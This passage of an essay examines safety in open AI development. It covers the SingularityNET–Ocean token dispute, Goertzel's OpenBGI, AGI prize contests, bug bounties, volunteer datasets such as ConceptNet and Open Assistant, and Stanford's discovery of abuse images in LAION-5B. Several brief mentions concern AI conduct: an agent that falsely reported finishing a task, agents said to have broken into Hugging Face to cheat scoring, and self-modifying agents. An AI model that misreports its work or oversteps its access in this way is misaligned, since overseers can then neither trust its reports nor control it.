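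The merger was loose, and exchanging tokens was optional. Holders could trade AGIX and Ocean's token, OCEAN, for FET at fixed rates. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* explains that each foundation kept its own governance. Ocean left in October 2025, saying it wanted independent funding and control over its token's economics. By then holders had converted about 81% of the OCEAN supply.

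Fetch.ai's company Fetch Compute and three token holders sued Ocean and its founders in New York on 4 November over about 700 million OCEAN tokens. The plaintiffs say Ocean had promised to reserve these for community rewards. Ocean had described OceanDAO, which held the tokens, as fully decentralised and autonomous, with automatic contracts paying out the rewards, but the plaintiffs allege that a small group controlled the tokens. According to their account, reported in CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, Ocean moved OceanDAO's assets to a Cayman Islands company in June 2025, converted 661 million OCEAN into 286 million FET and sold about 263 million of the FET. The sales would have equalled more than 10% of the FET in circulation.

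Ocean disputes these allegations. Its lawyer said the suit seemed designed for social media rather than for success in court. On 24 October, in a post collected by the blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps, Cointelegraph had reported that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to settle the dispute, but the suit followed eleven days later. In February 2026 the founders and an associated organisation argued that the New York court had no jurisdiction over them, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025).

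Two of the defendants, Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy, were named to lead the Alliance when it began, along with Goertzel and Fetch.ai's Humayun Sheikh. Goertzel told CryptoSlate that some of Ocean's actions had unpleasantly surprised him but the Alliance was still moving towards decentralised AGI.

The alleged losses in this dispute were financial, and no AI system misbehaved. But token holders had voted on the merger without agreeing on who controlled one of the largest pools of tokens involved, or what its owners could do with it. Similar uncertainty about who controlled the computers running a dangerous system would make a vote to pause it just as hard to enforce.

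### Hyperon and OpenBGI in 2026

Hyperon has a new AtomSpace, new versions of PLN and ECAN, and its own programming language, MeTTa, which lets different kinds of knowledge and reasoning work together. OmegaClaw adds some of these parts to a language-model agent, giving it long-term memory and symbolic reasoning. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel described the technical infrastructure as early but scalable, and his team was still building the full human-level architecture on top of it. The Alliance's blockchain, ASI:Chain, is another part of the plan and launched at the development stage in November 2025, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025).

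In two 2026 posts, Goertzel makes strong claims about the software's understanding of itself. He wants an AGI to interpret its actions in light of who it is and whom it is dealing with, and he sees the OmegaClaw agents' revisions of their own code as an early form of AI improving AI. Both claims are about what a program can do, and software can store and consult a description of itself and edit its own code without being conscious. These abilities would therefore not show self-awareness in the everyday sense. Neither post gives test results showing how well the agents do these things.

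A reader of the OpenBGI announcement questioned whether Hyperon's built-in reasoning was needed. The reader pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which writes out its plans as programs or text, runs them, checks the results and tries again. The reader argued that people work in much the same way, and that earlier AI research had suffered from putting internal rigour ahead of adaptable rules of thumb. If the reader is right, a developer could get some of Hyperon's promised transparency from an ordinary language model, although the model's written steps may not show everything that influenced its answer.

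Goertzel is forming OpenBGI (Open Beneficial General Intelligence) to bring Hyperon into use. A foundation would hold the open-source code and have "irrevocable" responsibility for the beneficial mission, while a separate company, OpenBGI Labs, would handle commercial work. He wants this structure because he thinks trust in founders does not survive financial pressure, and he cites OpenAI's move from a nonprofit to a "capped profit" company. The announcement does not explain what legal arrangement would make the foundation's role irrevocable, or who could enforce it.

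Goertzel thought human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months, though he said it could easily take 36 to 48. He was still looking for senior staff, researchers and investors. On his shorter forecast, OpenBGI would have little more than a year to set up its governance and prepare to oversee a human-level AI. Goertzel and Pitt had wanted to start early to avoid such pressure.

### The seven hinges

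Goertzel's latest case for open development starts with a lower standard than Friendliness. He thinks people use "alignment" to mean both that an AI shares human values and that it does nothing horrible to humanity. He calls the second "acatastrophe" and argues that only it is necessary for survival. He criticises Anthropic for relying on an option to slow or pause development, and OpenAI for relying on American leadership and better defences. In his view, the effect of either policy depends on seven conditions he calls hinges.

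If the first AGI needs a giant computing centre, governments could find and monitor the centre, and may be able to stop the AGI from being built. Hyperon is meant to run on ordinary, scattered machines, so Goertzel concludes that an enforceable pause is impossible and the only choice is between different decentralised designs. His conclusion assumes that Hyperon succeeds. If it does, his own project will have helped to remove governments' ability to stop AGI.

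He also asks whether people can see what an AGI is doing, and how fast it will improve. Hyperon's stored knowledge and chains of reasoning are easier to inspect than a neural network, and he expects it to improve in small, readable steps, though he does not claim to know how quickly. But OmegaClaw also contains a language model, so people can read only part of what drives its behaviour. One commenter on the post described an AI agent that falsely reported completing a task. A separate program caught the error by checking what had actually happened, without reading the agent's reasoning.

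The hardest part of the argument concerns forks, the risk that Goertzel conceded in 2012. He now says that someone could copy Hyperon's code but not the running network around it, with its shared knowledge, cooperating agents and reputation records. As more people joined, he argues, the network would improve faster than any copy, so a malicious group would fall further behind. This protection depends on a large network that does not yet exist, and anyone who copied the code before the network grew large would lose little. A network that is hard to copy also makes the right to take the code and leave less useful to honest users, for whom it is one of the main defences against bad leadership.

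Goertzel admits that a well-resourced opponent, such as a state, might rebuild enough of the network's advantages. An attacker might also only need to lead in one dangerous field. He imagines a terrorist group using an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the main network to design a biological weapon. The example bears on another key question, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Thousands of independent observers could quickly find and fix a software flaw, but they could not undo the release of a biological virus.

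The remaining question is whether the people in charge want what is good for humanity and are competent enough to achieve it. Goertzel argues that a decentralised network would reflect its many participants, whereas a company serves its shareholders and a state seeks its own dominance. He concedes that the largest token holders could take control of the voting, and that he and his colleagues have no proven solution. ASI:Chain is supposed to limit the power of these holders by giving weight to reputation and setting constitutional limits on what a majority can do. Those limits would have to bind members who want to leave with their assets, and the Alliance had not managed to bind Ocean in this way.

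## Prize contests and bounties

SingularityNET's token holders chose which developers to pay before the work began, whereas the organiser of a prize contest pays the winners afterwards. The organiser announces a test, a scoring method and a sum of money, and strangers then work on the problem however they like. Nobody has to vet the entrants or agree on a design, so a contest is an easy way to coordinate people who have never met. But the organiser has no control over what entrants build along the way, or what the losers do with their work. Almost the only way the organiser can ask for safe entries is through the rules for winning.

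### GoodAI's General AI Challenge

Marek Rosa, founder of a successful computer games studio, put $10 million into GoodAI, a Prague company trying to build general AI. In February 2017 he launched the General AI Challenge, with $5 million in prizes to be spread over several years (Rosa, 2017). He described GoodAI's mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible" and joked that he hoped to get there before the money ran out.

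The first round offered $50,000 for work on gradual learning, the ability to use old skills to learn new ones faster. Each entrant's program exchanged characters with a test environment that signalled whether the program was doing well. In one of the simplest practice tasks, the environment secretly picked a character and the program had to discover that it should reply with that character. A programmer who tried this task by hand commented on Rosa's post that he couldn't solve it until he read the code. When GoodAI had people try the tasks, some got stuck near the start, but somebody solved every task.

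GoodAI judged the agents on secret tasks, similar to the practice ones, so that nobody could program the answers in advance. According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, the best agent came close to completing 25% of them. Some agents used their full 24 hours of computing time on the first task. More than 500 people registered, but GoodAI received only 13 entries, including eight agents. It awarded no main prize, and the jury split $7,000 among four finalists for their ideas. The finalists were a former astronaut, a physicist, a computer scientist and a Microsoft engineer who had spent almost 150 hours of his spare time on his agent.

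The main prize was for completing all the tasks in the fewest steps, and the ideas prize was judged on how promising a design was for gradual learning. Neither had a safety criterion, although the jury included Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety. Entrants could share their work as they wished, and GoodAI claimed no exclusive rights to it.

The second round, in 2018, asked for ways to avoid a race in which developers neglect safety precautions to get ahead, or a few people keep all the benefits. Rosa (2018) reported 194 registrations and 59 entries in *Solving the AI Race finalists*. Five judges, including Rosa, scored a shortlist on impact, feasibility, ethics, novelty and how likely the people involved were to accept the idea. Three entries won $3,000 each and three others won $2,000 each. The winning proposals included self-regulation by developers, a professional guild for AI engineers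 and a theory of when countries would cooperate.

The judges concluded that no entry offered a complete, robust solution. Rosa expected the next round to use concrete measures and test how well solutions held up. GoodAI had also planned to repeat the gradual learning round, but its later summary, *General AI Challenge*, lists only the two rounds already held. The cash prizes totaled $22,000, less than 0.5% of the announced fund.

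Rosa invited the winners to discuss their proposals at a conference in Prague, and Yampolskiy invited them to submit papers to a special issue of a journal. The collected issue, *Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy and Duettmann, 2020), includes only one of the six winning teams, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger. With a third author, they had developed their entry, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, into *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. In the entry, they pointed out that most safety proposals are "local", because they explain how to control one particular AI. A "global" solution would have to ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous, for example through a worldwide ban. This distinction matters for open projects because a careful team's local solution does nothing about a careless team that copies its code.

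The round produced at least one serious paper, but GoodAI never held the follow-up meant to test the ideas. When the company later offered research grants, VentureBeat quoted its aim as developing "safe general AI" as fast as possible, while the 2017 launch post had stated the same aim without the word "safe".

### The Hutter Prize

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has run a contest since 2006 for compressing text from Wikipedia without losing any characters. He regards compression as a path to general AI because a program has to predict text well to store it compactly. If a program gives "Paris" a probability of 1/2 after "The capital of France is", storing the word takes one bit. At a probability of 1/1,024, it takes ten. The ideal length is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the program gave the word. A program with a better model of grammar and facts predicts the text more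 accurately and produces a smaller file.

Since 2020 the task has been to compress one gigabyte of text, and the prize has been worth a nominal €500,000. Entrants who beat the record by at least 1% receive the same percentage of that sum. In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the record by 1.59%, to about 110.8 megabytes, and earned €7,950. That was the eighth award and the latest listed as of April 2026. The eight awards totaled less than €40,000.

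This contest needs no hidden test. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program, so an entrant gains nothing by hiding part of the text inside the program. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, argues that this scoring method is more reliable than a secret test set, because nobody can be certain that the test set has not leaked.

Under the Hutter Prize rules, a program must run without a graphics processor, use at most 10 gigabytes of memory, and finish in about 50 hours on the judges' test laptop. It may not use the internet or any outside files. Before the organisers pay, the winner must publish documented source code under an open-source licence, and the public has at least 30 days to comment on the entry.

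The requirement to publish source code lets entrants build on each other's work without arranging to cooperate. The 2026 entry *cmix-obias* is a modified copy of another entrant's program, which builds on Orav and Knoll's program and several older ones. Winners up to 2017 did not publish their final source code, so their successors had to start from earlier public versions.

The hardware limits keep the contest open to people without much money, but they also exclude some of the strongest methods. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026), entered in a separate benchmark, compressed the same gigabyte to 105.4 megabytes, about 5% below the prize record, with a neural network that keeps learning as it reads the file. Downing (2026) reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that it needs two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week to run, so it could not qualify for the prize.

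### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize tests whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In the original puzzles, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. The best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version of the test, for $0.20 of computing per puzzle, and no one won the grand prize.

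The organisers publish some puzzles for practice and withhold others. The guide *Navigating ARC-AGI* describes a "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles, used to test both commercial and open models, and a private set of 120 used to decide the contest. Entries have no internet access while they work on the private set. Otherwise an entry could send the puzzles to its author, or pass them to a stronger model and return that model's answers.

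For 2026 the organisers offered $2 million and added a third version of the test, made of small video games whose goals the player has to discover. A perfect score on it would earn $700,000. AI systems had nearly solved the first two versions by the time it launched in March, but The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on the new one. Tufa Labs, the company that published tufazip, took first place at the June milestone. Its entry, The Duck, is a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The organisers scheduled the final results for 4 December 2026.

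To be eligible for the ARC Prize, entrants must release their own code and methods under a licence that lets anyone reuse them almost without conditions. Its three stated goals are to bring more researchers to new ideas, make open-source progress towards AGI, and accelerate the discovery of AGI. Like Hibbard, the organisers present openness as a way to make AGI benefit everyone, but safety is not among the stated goals.

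### Whom the rules protect

Most of the safeguards in these contests exist to keep the competition fair.

| Rule | Where it applies | Whom or what it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test tasks | GoodAI's first round, ARC | The score, from prepared answers |
| Program size counts | Hutter | The score, from hidden copies of the text |
| No internet during judging | Hutter, ARC | The score, from outside help; also outsiders, while judging lasts |
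| Hardware limits | Hutter | Entrants who cannot afford large computers |
| Isolated containers | Hutter, on trial | Judges and other people who test entries |
| Published code | Hutter, ARC | Later entrants, and anyone who wants to inspect it |

To verify an entry, the Hutter Prize judges have to run a stranger's program on their own machines, and a hostile entrant could use it to attack them. In August 2026, Bowery (*Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, 2026) announced a test version of a tool that runs each entry in a container, a form of sandbox, with few privileges. The tool first checks that the host computer's own defences are on, and warns that these checks cannot rule out an unpatched flaw in the operating system.

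Banning internet access also keeps a misbehaving entry contained, but only while the judges are running it. Anyone who later downloads the published code can connect it to the internet or other systems. Publication benefits the public most, but it carries the same risks as any other open release.

### Bounties for features and flaws

A bounty is a smaller prize for a specific piece of work, and some open-source AI projects offer them for features. The company behind tinygrad, software for training and running neural networks, publishes a list of wanted features with the payment for each, and pays when a maintainer merges the code. Unlike a contest entry, which can remain a separate program, merged code reaches the project's users, so their safety again depends on the maintainer's review.

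Bug bounties pay people to report flaws, so they are the only prizes here that directly reward looking for harm. The security company Protect AI bought the bounty platform huntr in 2023 and dedicated it to AI and machine-learning software. In October 2024, Protect AI disclosed more than 30 flaws reported through huntr, including some in LocalAI, which lets people run language models on their own computers. Many volunteer projects could not afford to hire specialists to look for such flaws.

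The drawback is that somebody has to check every report, including the worthless ones. Language models have made it very easy to write a report that looks plausible. The clearest example comes from outside AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, ended its bounty programme in January 2026. The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019, but by 2025 fewer than one report in twenty was genuine. Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to send bad reports. A small AI project with one or two maintainers would have even less time to check them.

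Bowery said that the Hutter Prize was also receiving more entries, at 30 times the earlier rate, and gave this as one reason for automating part of the judging. He did not say how many of the new entries were poor. A program can measure a file's size, but it is much harder to automate deciding whether a reported flaw is real or a new feature is safe.

### Were the entries too weak to need safety rules?

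As far as is known, none of the three contests required a winning system to be safe. GoodAI's second round came closest, since it judged proposals partly on their ethics and benefit to humanity, but the entries were documents rather than working systems. The organisers' best defence is that a safety test would have been pointless for the programs people submitted.

For most entries, a safety review would have taken up the judges' time without protecting anyone. GoodAI's strongest agent failed about three-quarters of a set of simple character games. A Hutter Prize program may be built to compress one file and reject all others. The paper that won the ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025 describes a puzzle-solving model with about 7 million parameters, while a typical large language model has billions.

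Recent ARC entries fit the defence less well. The Duck contains a language model that writes and runs its own code, as many general-purpose agents do. SOAR, another 2025 paper prize winner, improves a language model by training it further on its own attempts at puzzles. Neither is known to have caused harm, and both were built for a narrow test, but other developers can reuse the methods for wider tasks. A more capable entry might also try to cheat the test's scoring, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done when they broke into Hugging Face.

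These contests are meant to lead to programs that are neither weak nor narrow, so the defence also cannot justify leaving safety out of the rules for good. Hutter writes in his FAQ that most people would agree that a compressor tuned to exceed human performance in human environments would be AGI. Under the present rules, the judges would check such a program's size, speed, memory use and licence. Outsiders could raise the alarm during the 30-day comment period, but the rules require the program to be free to download during that time, so a warning would come after the release.

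## Training data written or gathered by volunteers

Most of these contests were open only to people who could program. Other projects have asked the public for data, which almost anyone can supply by typing in everyday facts, writing practice conversations or lending a computer to sort pictures from the web. Developers train their systems on this data, so one bad entry can affect many systems. These projects have relied mainly on agreement between volunteers and on automatic filters to keep bad entries out.

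### Facts typed in by the public

Marvin Minsky, Push Singh, Catherine Havasi and others started Open Mind Common Sense at the MIT Media Lab in 1999 to give computers the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. Visitors to its website saw a prompt or a picture and typed a few words or a simple sentence in reply. By the time the project ended in 2016, more than 15,000 people had contributed over a million facts in English.

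Chris McKinstry ran Mindpixel from 2000 to 2005 to collect only statements that were plainly true or false. He gathered about 80,000, on matters such as whether the sun is bigger than a person's foot. He also proposed using them to test how human a program seemed, based on how often its yes-or-no answers matched people's.

Mindpixel had participants check each other's statements. Before submitting a statement, a participant had to judge 20 statements by other people. Twenty anonymous participants then judged the new statement. The project lowered the status of participants who regularly disagreed with the majority, and eventually excluded them. It also lowered the status of participants whose statements others could not agree on.

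Agreement of this kind is good at catching mistakes that people make independently, but not prejudices that they share. Suppose a simple majority of 20 people decides. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting an error such as "Paris is in Spain", the chance that 11 or more accept it is less than one in a million. But if 70% of all participants share a prejudice, a majority of a random 20 will endorse it about 95% of the time. Excluding dissenters could make this worse, because someone who often rejected common prejudices would look much like a vandal.

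### Prejudice in ConceptNet

Researchers turned the sentences from Open Mind Common Sense into ConceptNet, a network in which each entry joins two concepts through a relation such as "is used for". Others then built ConceptNet into programs that answer questions or hold conversations. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) audited ConceptNet for harmful generalisations and found entries that linked "lawyer" to "dishonest" and "church" to "brain washing".

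They began with 329 words for groups of people, sorted by origin, gender, religion and profession, and extracted the more than 100,000 entries that contained one. They converted each entry into a sentence and hid the group's name so that it could not affect the ratings. One classifier then rated the sentence's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and another rated its "regard", or how favourably it presented the group.

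About 4.5% of the entries were not neutral in sentiment, and 3.4% were not neutral in regard. These figures include flattering generalisations as well as hostile ones. The rates varied widely between groups, and for some words as many as 17% of the entries showed negative regard.

The percentages are rough. Mehrabi and colleagues paid workers to label 3,000 ConceptNet entries, and the sentiment classifier found only 26% of those the workers considered prejudiced. The regard classifier found 70%, but about two-thirds of the entries it flagged as prejudiced were false alarms. The workers also often disagreed about which entries were prejudiced, with an agreement score of 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

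ConceptNet also contains knowledge from expert-made sources, so volunteers did not necessarily write every offensive entry. The audit also covered GenericsKB, a collection of sentences taken from websites, and found that more than 36% of its statements about the chosen groups were not neutral. Volunteers who try to state common sense may write more fairly than the web at large, but the difference may also arise because many ConceptNet entries are bare definitions, such as that an American is a citizen of America, which leave little room for opinion.

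The prejudice also appeared in systems that used the data. COMeT, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on ConceptNet to generate new commonsense statements, produced claims that Muslims cause terrorism and that Mexicans cause poverty. On average, about 25% of its statements about religious groups showed negative regard, a higher share than for any single group in ConceptNet. Fine-tuning may have amplified the prejudice, or some of it may have come from the text used to train the underlying model.

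Mehrabi and colleagues then retrained COMeT on only the entries that both classifiers rated neutral, which removed useful knowledge along with the prejudice. Human raters judged 60.5% of the new model's statements to be neutral, up from 55.8%, but the statements' quality score fell from 55.8% to 49.9%.

### Open Assistant's conversations

Two decades after Mindpixel, volunteers did similar work for chatbots. A model trained only to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on good answers written by people and on people's rankings of competing answers. Such data is expensive, and companies often keep it private. In 2023 the Open Assistant project published a free collection of it. The project was closely tied to LAION, a German nonprofit that builds open datasets. LAION describes its overall goal as open community work to "let AGI benefit humankind even faster".

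*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection produced by more than 13,500 volunteers. The collection contains 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages. People submitted all but 8,576 of the messages.

The website divided each conversation into small tasks for different people. One volunteer might write an opening request, such as a question about mending a bicycle, and several others would check whether it was suitable. Other volunteers wrote competing replies in the role of the assistant, and others ranked them. Volunteers could continue the conversation from any reply, so it branched like a tree. They wrote so many opening requests that the project held a lottery to choose which to continue. Only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees were complete when the project published the data.

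Open Assistant used human moderators as well as volunteers' votes. If several users marked a message as spam, the system removed it automatically. Messages that users labelled as hate speech, sexual content or personal information went to the moderators, who could delete a single message or everything a user had written. A "Trollboard", visible only in the moderators' section, ranked users by the complaints and negative votes against them. The moderators' decisions did not depend on a majority, but they relied heavily on users to report problems, so they would be less likely to see a prejudiced answer that most volunteers found acceptable.

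Under the written guidelines, volunteers were to warn users about dangerous activities and the weaknesses of AI assistants, and to refuse requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content. The guidelines did not require them to refuse whole categories of request.

To test the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector on 74,781 messages, of which the project had deleted 3,422. The deleted messages scored higher on every measure, averaging 1.39% for sexual explicitness against 0.18% for the messages the project kept. This is evidence that moderators removed some of the worst material, but the test does not measure how much they missed. Even the deleted messages had low average scores, partly because moderators also removed messages for factual errors or bad grammar, so the detector could not have replaced the moderators.

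The contributors also did not represent the general public. In a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1% of respondents identified as male, and the median age was 26. About 2% of the volunteers (270 people) answered, and active members were the most likely to respond. A small number of enthusiasts had also written a large share of the messages, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that the data probably gave too much weight to their values and interests. When volunteers rank answers, their values influence which answers a future assistant is trained to give.

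They also warned that unsafe messages might remain in the data, and that models trained on it might behave unsafely and were probably vulnerable to prompt injection. They recommended using their models only for academic research, but they released the code and data under a fully permissive licence, so nobody who used the data had to follow this advice. The project's own models scored at most 20% on a standard programming test, where ChatGPT scored 72%, although one of them beat ChatGPT in a rating of chat quality. Because the models' abilities were so uneven, a lack of reported serious harm would be weak evidence that the moderation worked well.

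### How LAION-5B was assembled

LAION had already published a far larger dataset in 2022, and people had looked at almost none of it. The dataset, LAION-5B, contains 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and the web address of an image. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explained in *LAION-5B* that the developers worked without pay and that members of LAION's chat server ran the collection software on their own computers. The companies Stability AI and Hugging Face sponsored the work.

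The software took image addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with each image's alt-text, a description that websites provide for people who cannot see the image. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each description matched its image and discarded the poor matches, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

A picture that matches its caption may still be unsuitable for training. In its 2024 review of an earlier audit, *Who's in and who's out?* describes hypothetical examples in which CLIP would accept a racist description and reject a harmless one. LAION also used CLIP to search for illegal images, and removed those it found. It kept other pornographic and offensive images but tagged them so that researchers could study them and other users could filter them out. EleutherAI made similar choices about text in the Pile, as did BigScience in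 its data rules.

Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended that only academic researchers use the dataset. They consulted the University of Washington, which decided the project did not need its ethics review because the data was public and the researchers did not intervene with the people shown. Ethics reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found no serious issues.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had already warned of problems in 2021, when they examined LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor, in *Multimodal datasets*. They found 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and 11,782 of these entries also contained a term they associated with pornography. LAION's tags rated 79% of those 11,782 as unlikely to be explicit. The list of terms was crude and included "hot", so some of the entries were probably harmless, but the researchers had also seen images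 of rape in the search results. In response, LAION improved its tags for the larger dataset but kept the material.

The same year, LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote on the group's public chat server that LAION had tried to remove links to child abuse images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious caption in LAION-5B through Hugging Face. An engineer answered seven months later that the link was dead and that he had removed the entry anyway.

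### How Stanford found the abuse images

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied online abuse, began a systematic search for child sexual abuse material in September 2023 after a tip from another researcher. US law forbids most researchers from viewing such material, even to confirm what it is. Thiel therefore relied on "hashes", digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise a known image without anyone at Stanford looking at it (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

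Thiel started with images that LAION's classifier had marked as probably explicit. He sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with the fingerprints of known abuse material and can recognise a picture despite small changes. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully examine such images, checked the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for images with similar content and sent those to PhotoDNA too. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 matches in one part of the dataset led to 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of them. Some were copies of the same image, and a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that is repeated in its training data.

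Thiel used two other methods to cover some of the gaps. The child safety organisation Thorn provided a classifier that could flag abuse images missing from the lists of known material. A US clearing house for reports of child exploitation supplied exact fingerprints, which Thiel could compare with the fingerprints in the dataset. In total he found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008.

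These counts were probably too low, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, and people who had downloaded the images earlier could still have trained models on them. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

LAION (2024) later reported a lower count. It compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with Thiel's own list, and found 2,236 matching links. LAION called this an upper limit on the links to material its partners knew about, and said the count refuted claims of many thousands. But LAION matched exact fingerprints, which miss an image if any detail of its file has changed, and no list includes images that nobody has reported. Its count therefore cannot rule out Thiel's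 higher estimate.

### Withdrawal and cleaning

LAION took down its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel published his report. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the people responsible first, so that they can act before a flaw becomes public. LAION was right that an earlier warning could have shortened the time the links were available, but the slow response to the August 2022 report weakens its case.

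Repairing the dataset was harder than deleting the bad links. Thousands of people could have copies of the original, and anyone who compared one with a version missing only those links would have a list of abuse images. Thiel came to think the datasets should be withdrawn from general use, or at least changed much more drastically.

To address this, LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries, which hid the illegal links among harmless ones. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, whose main version has about 5.5 billion entries and leaves out images that both the classifier and a search for suspicious words had flagged. A stricter version also removes most other explicit images. LAION deleted 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possible breaches of children's privacy, although it could confirm only some of them.

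People who want either version have to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. LAION also told holders of the original how to clean their copies but could not make them do so. Researchers have since used the cleaned data in papers such as *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

### What developers had already trained

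Before the withdrawal, developers had already used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone could download. The early versions learned from both explicit images and pictures of children, and Thiel told Hendrix that this combination enabled them to produce abuse images. He estimated that people had built thousands of further models on version 1.5 alone, many of them designed to produce explicit content. He also knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used such models to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

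It is less clear how much the illegal images themselves contributed. According to Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, they did not necessarily have a drastic effect beyond that of a model's ability to combine the concepts of sexual activity and children, but they probably had some influence, especially where an image appeared several times. Removing only the known abuse images would therefore have prevented further use of victims' pictures, but might not have stopped the models from producing new abuse images.

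Google trained the first version of its image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M. The developers audited the data, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and decided not to release the model.

The organisations involved each said that responsibility lay with someone else. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that Common Crawl's director said it was up to LAION to scan and filter what it took. LAION stressed that it distributed links, not images. Stability AI, which had funded the dataset, said that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5.

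Runway removed that model from Hugging Face in late August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report and a day before LAION released the cleaned data. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of old research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Removal could not solve the problem because, as Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre had already told O'Brien and Hadero, "that model is in the hands of many people on their local machines".

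### Did openness help?

LAION argues that an open dataset is safer because anyone can inspect it and help improve it. Thiel agreed that his study was possible only because the data was open. He suspected that companies with secret datasets had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted outsiders to be able to audit those too. He checked no other public dataset for the study, as Fortune (2023) noted, so LAION-5B may have looked unusually bad partly because someone had examined it.

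But inspection came after the data had spread. LAION-5B was public by August 2022, so people had at least 16 months to copy it and train models on it before LAION withdrew it.

Hibbard hoped that many people would find errors, but this also worked poorly here because the law prevented most of them from looking. Community members had seen disturbing captions and images, but they could not lawfully search for abuse material to learn how much there was. Thiel needed PhotoDNA and a partner with permission to verify the results. Publishing the data made his audit possible, but few people who downloaded it could have done the same.

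Thiel told Hendrix that a child safety organisation could have helped LAION filter out all the known abuse images while it was assembling the dataset. LAION had instead searched with keywords such as "underaged", a legal term that people who post such images are unlikely to use and that works poorly with an image model. Fortune reported Thiel's impression that AI enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures had built the dataset.

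Fingerprint lists are not freely available to every volunteer group. In a Hugging Face discussion started by mattmdjaga, *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a LAION member doubted that LAION had access to all of the US clearing house's fingerprints. But LAION obtained millions of fingerprints from the British and Canadian organisations when it repaired the dataset. It now recommends that anyone collecting training data from the web work with such organisations and use their lists.

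## EleutherAI's volunteer-built language models

EleutherAI's volunteers collected their own data and trained models on it, whereas LAION's volunteers collected data that other groups used for training. In 2021 and 2022, EleutherAI released the language models GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B as open counterparts to GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020 without publishing its weights. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman later told the US Senate that the founders thought this secrecy was holding back research, including research on the limitations and biases of such models (Biderman's written statement).

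### Who built the models and who decided

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020, after a conversation on another developer's chat server, run by Shawn Presser. They set up their own server on Discord, where anyone who joined could offer to help. Laurence Golding, a web developer, joined through a Reddit post, spent a month collecting and processing text, and became a co-author of the paper on the group's dataset. Another member, Horace He, wrote in EleutherAI's history of its first year that the people who stayed shared only an interest in advancing AI research.

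Leahy already had access to TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks, through a research programme. The group used them to train two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, or weights. Members considered them practice for something larger, left the finished models in storage for months, and released them in March 2021. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version closest in size.

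For a still larger model, EleutherAI got free graphics processors from CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. In return, it promised to thank the company prominently, work on a compressed version that would be easier to run, and publish the weights. EleutherAI had already planned to publish them, but the deal made this a commitment before the model had been trained or tested.

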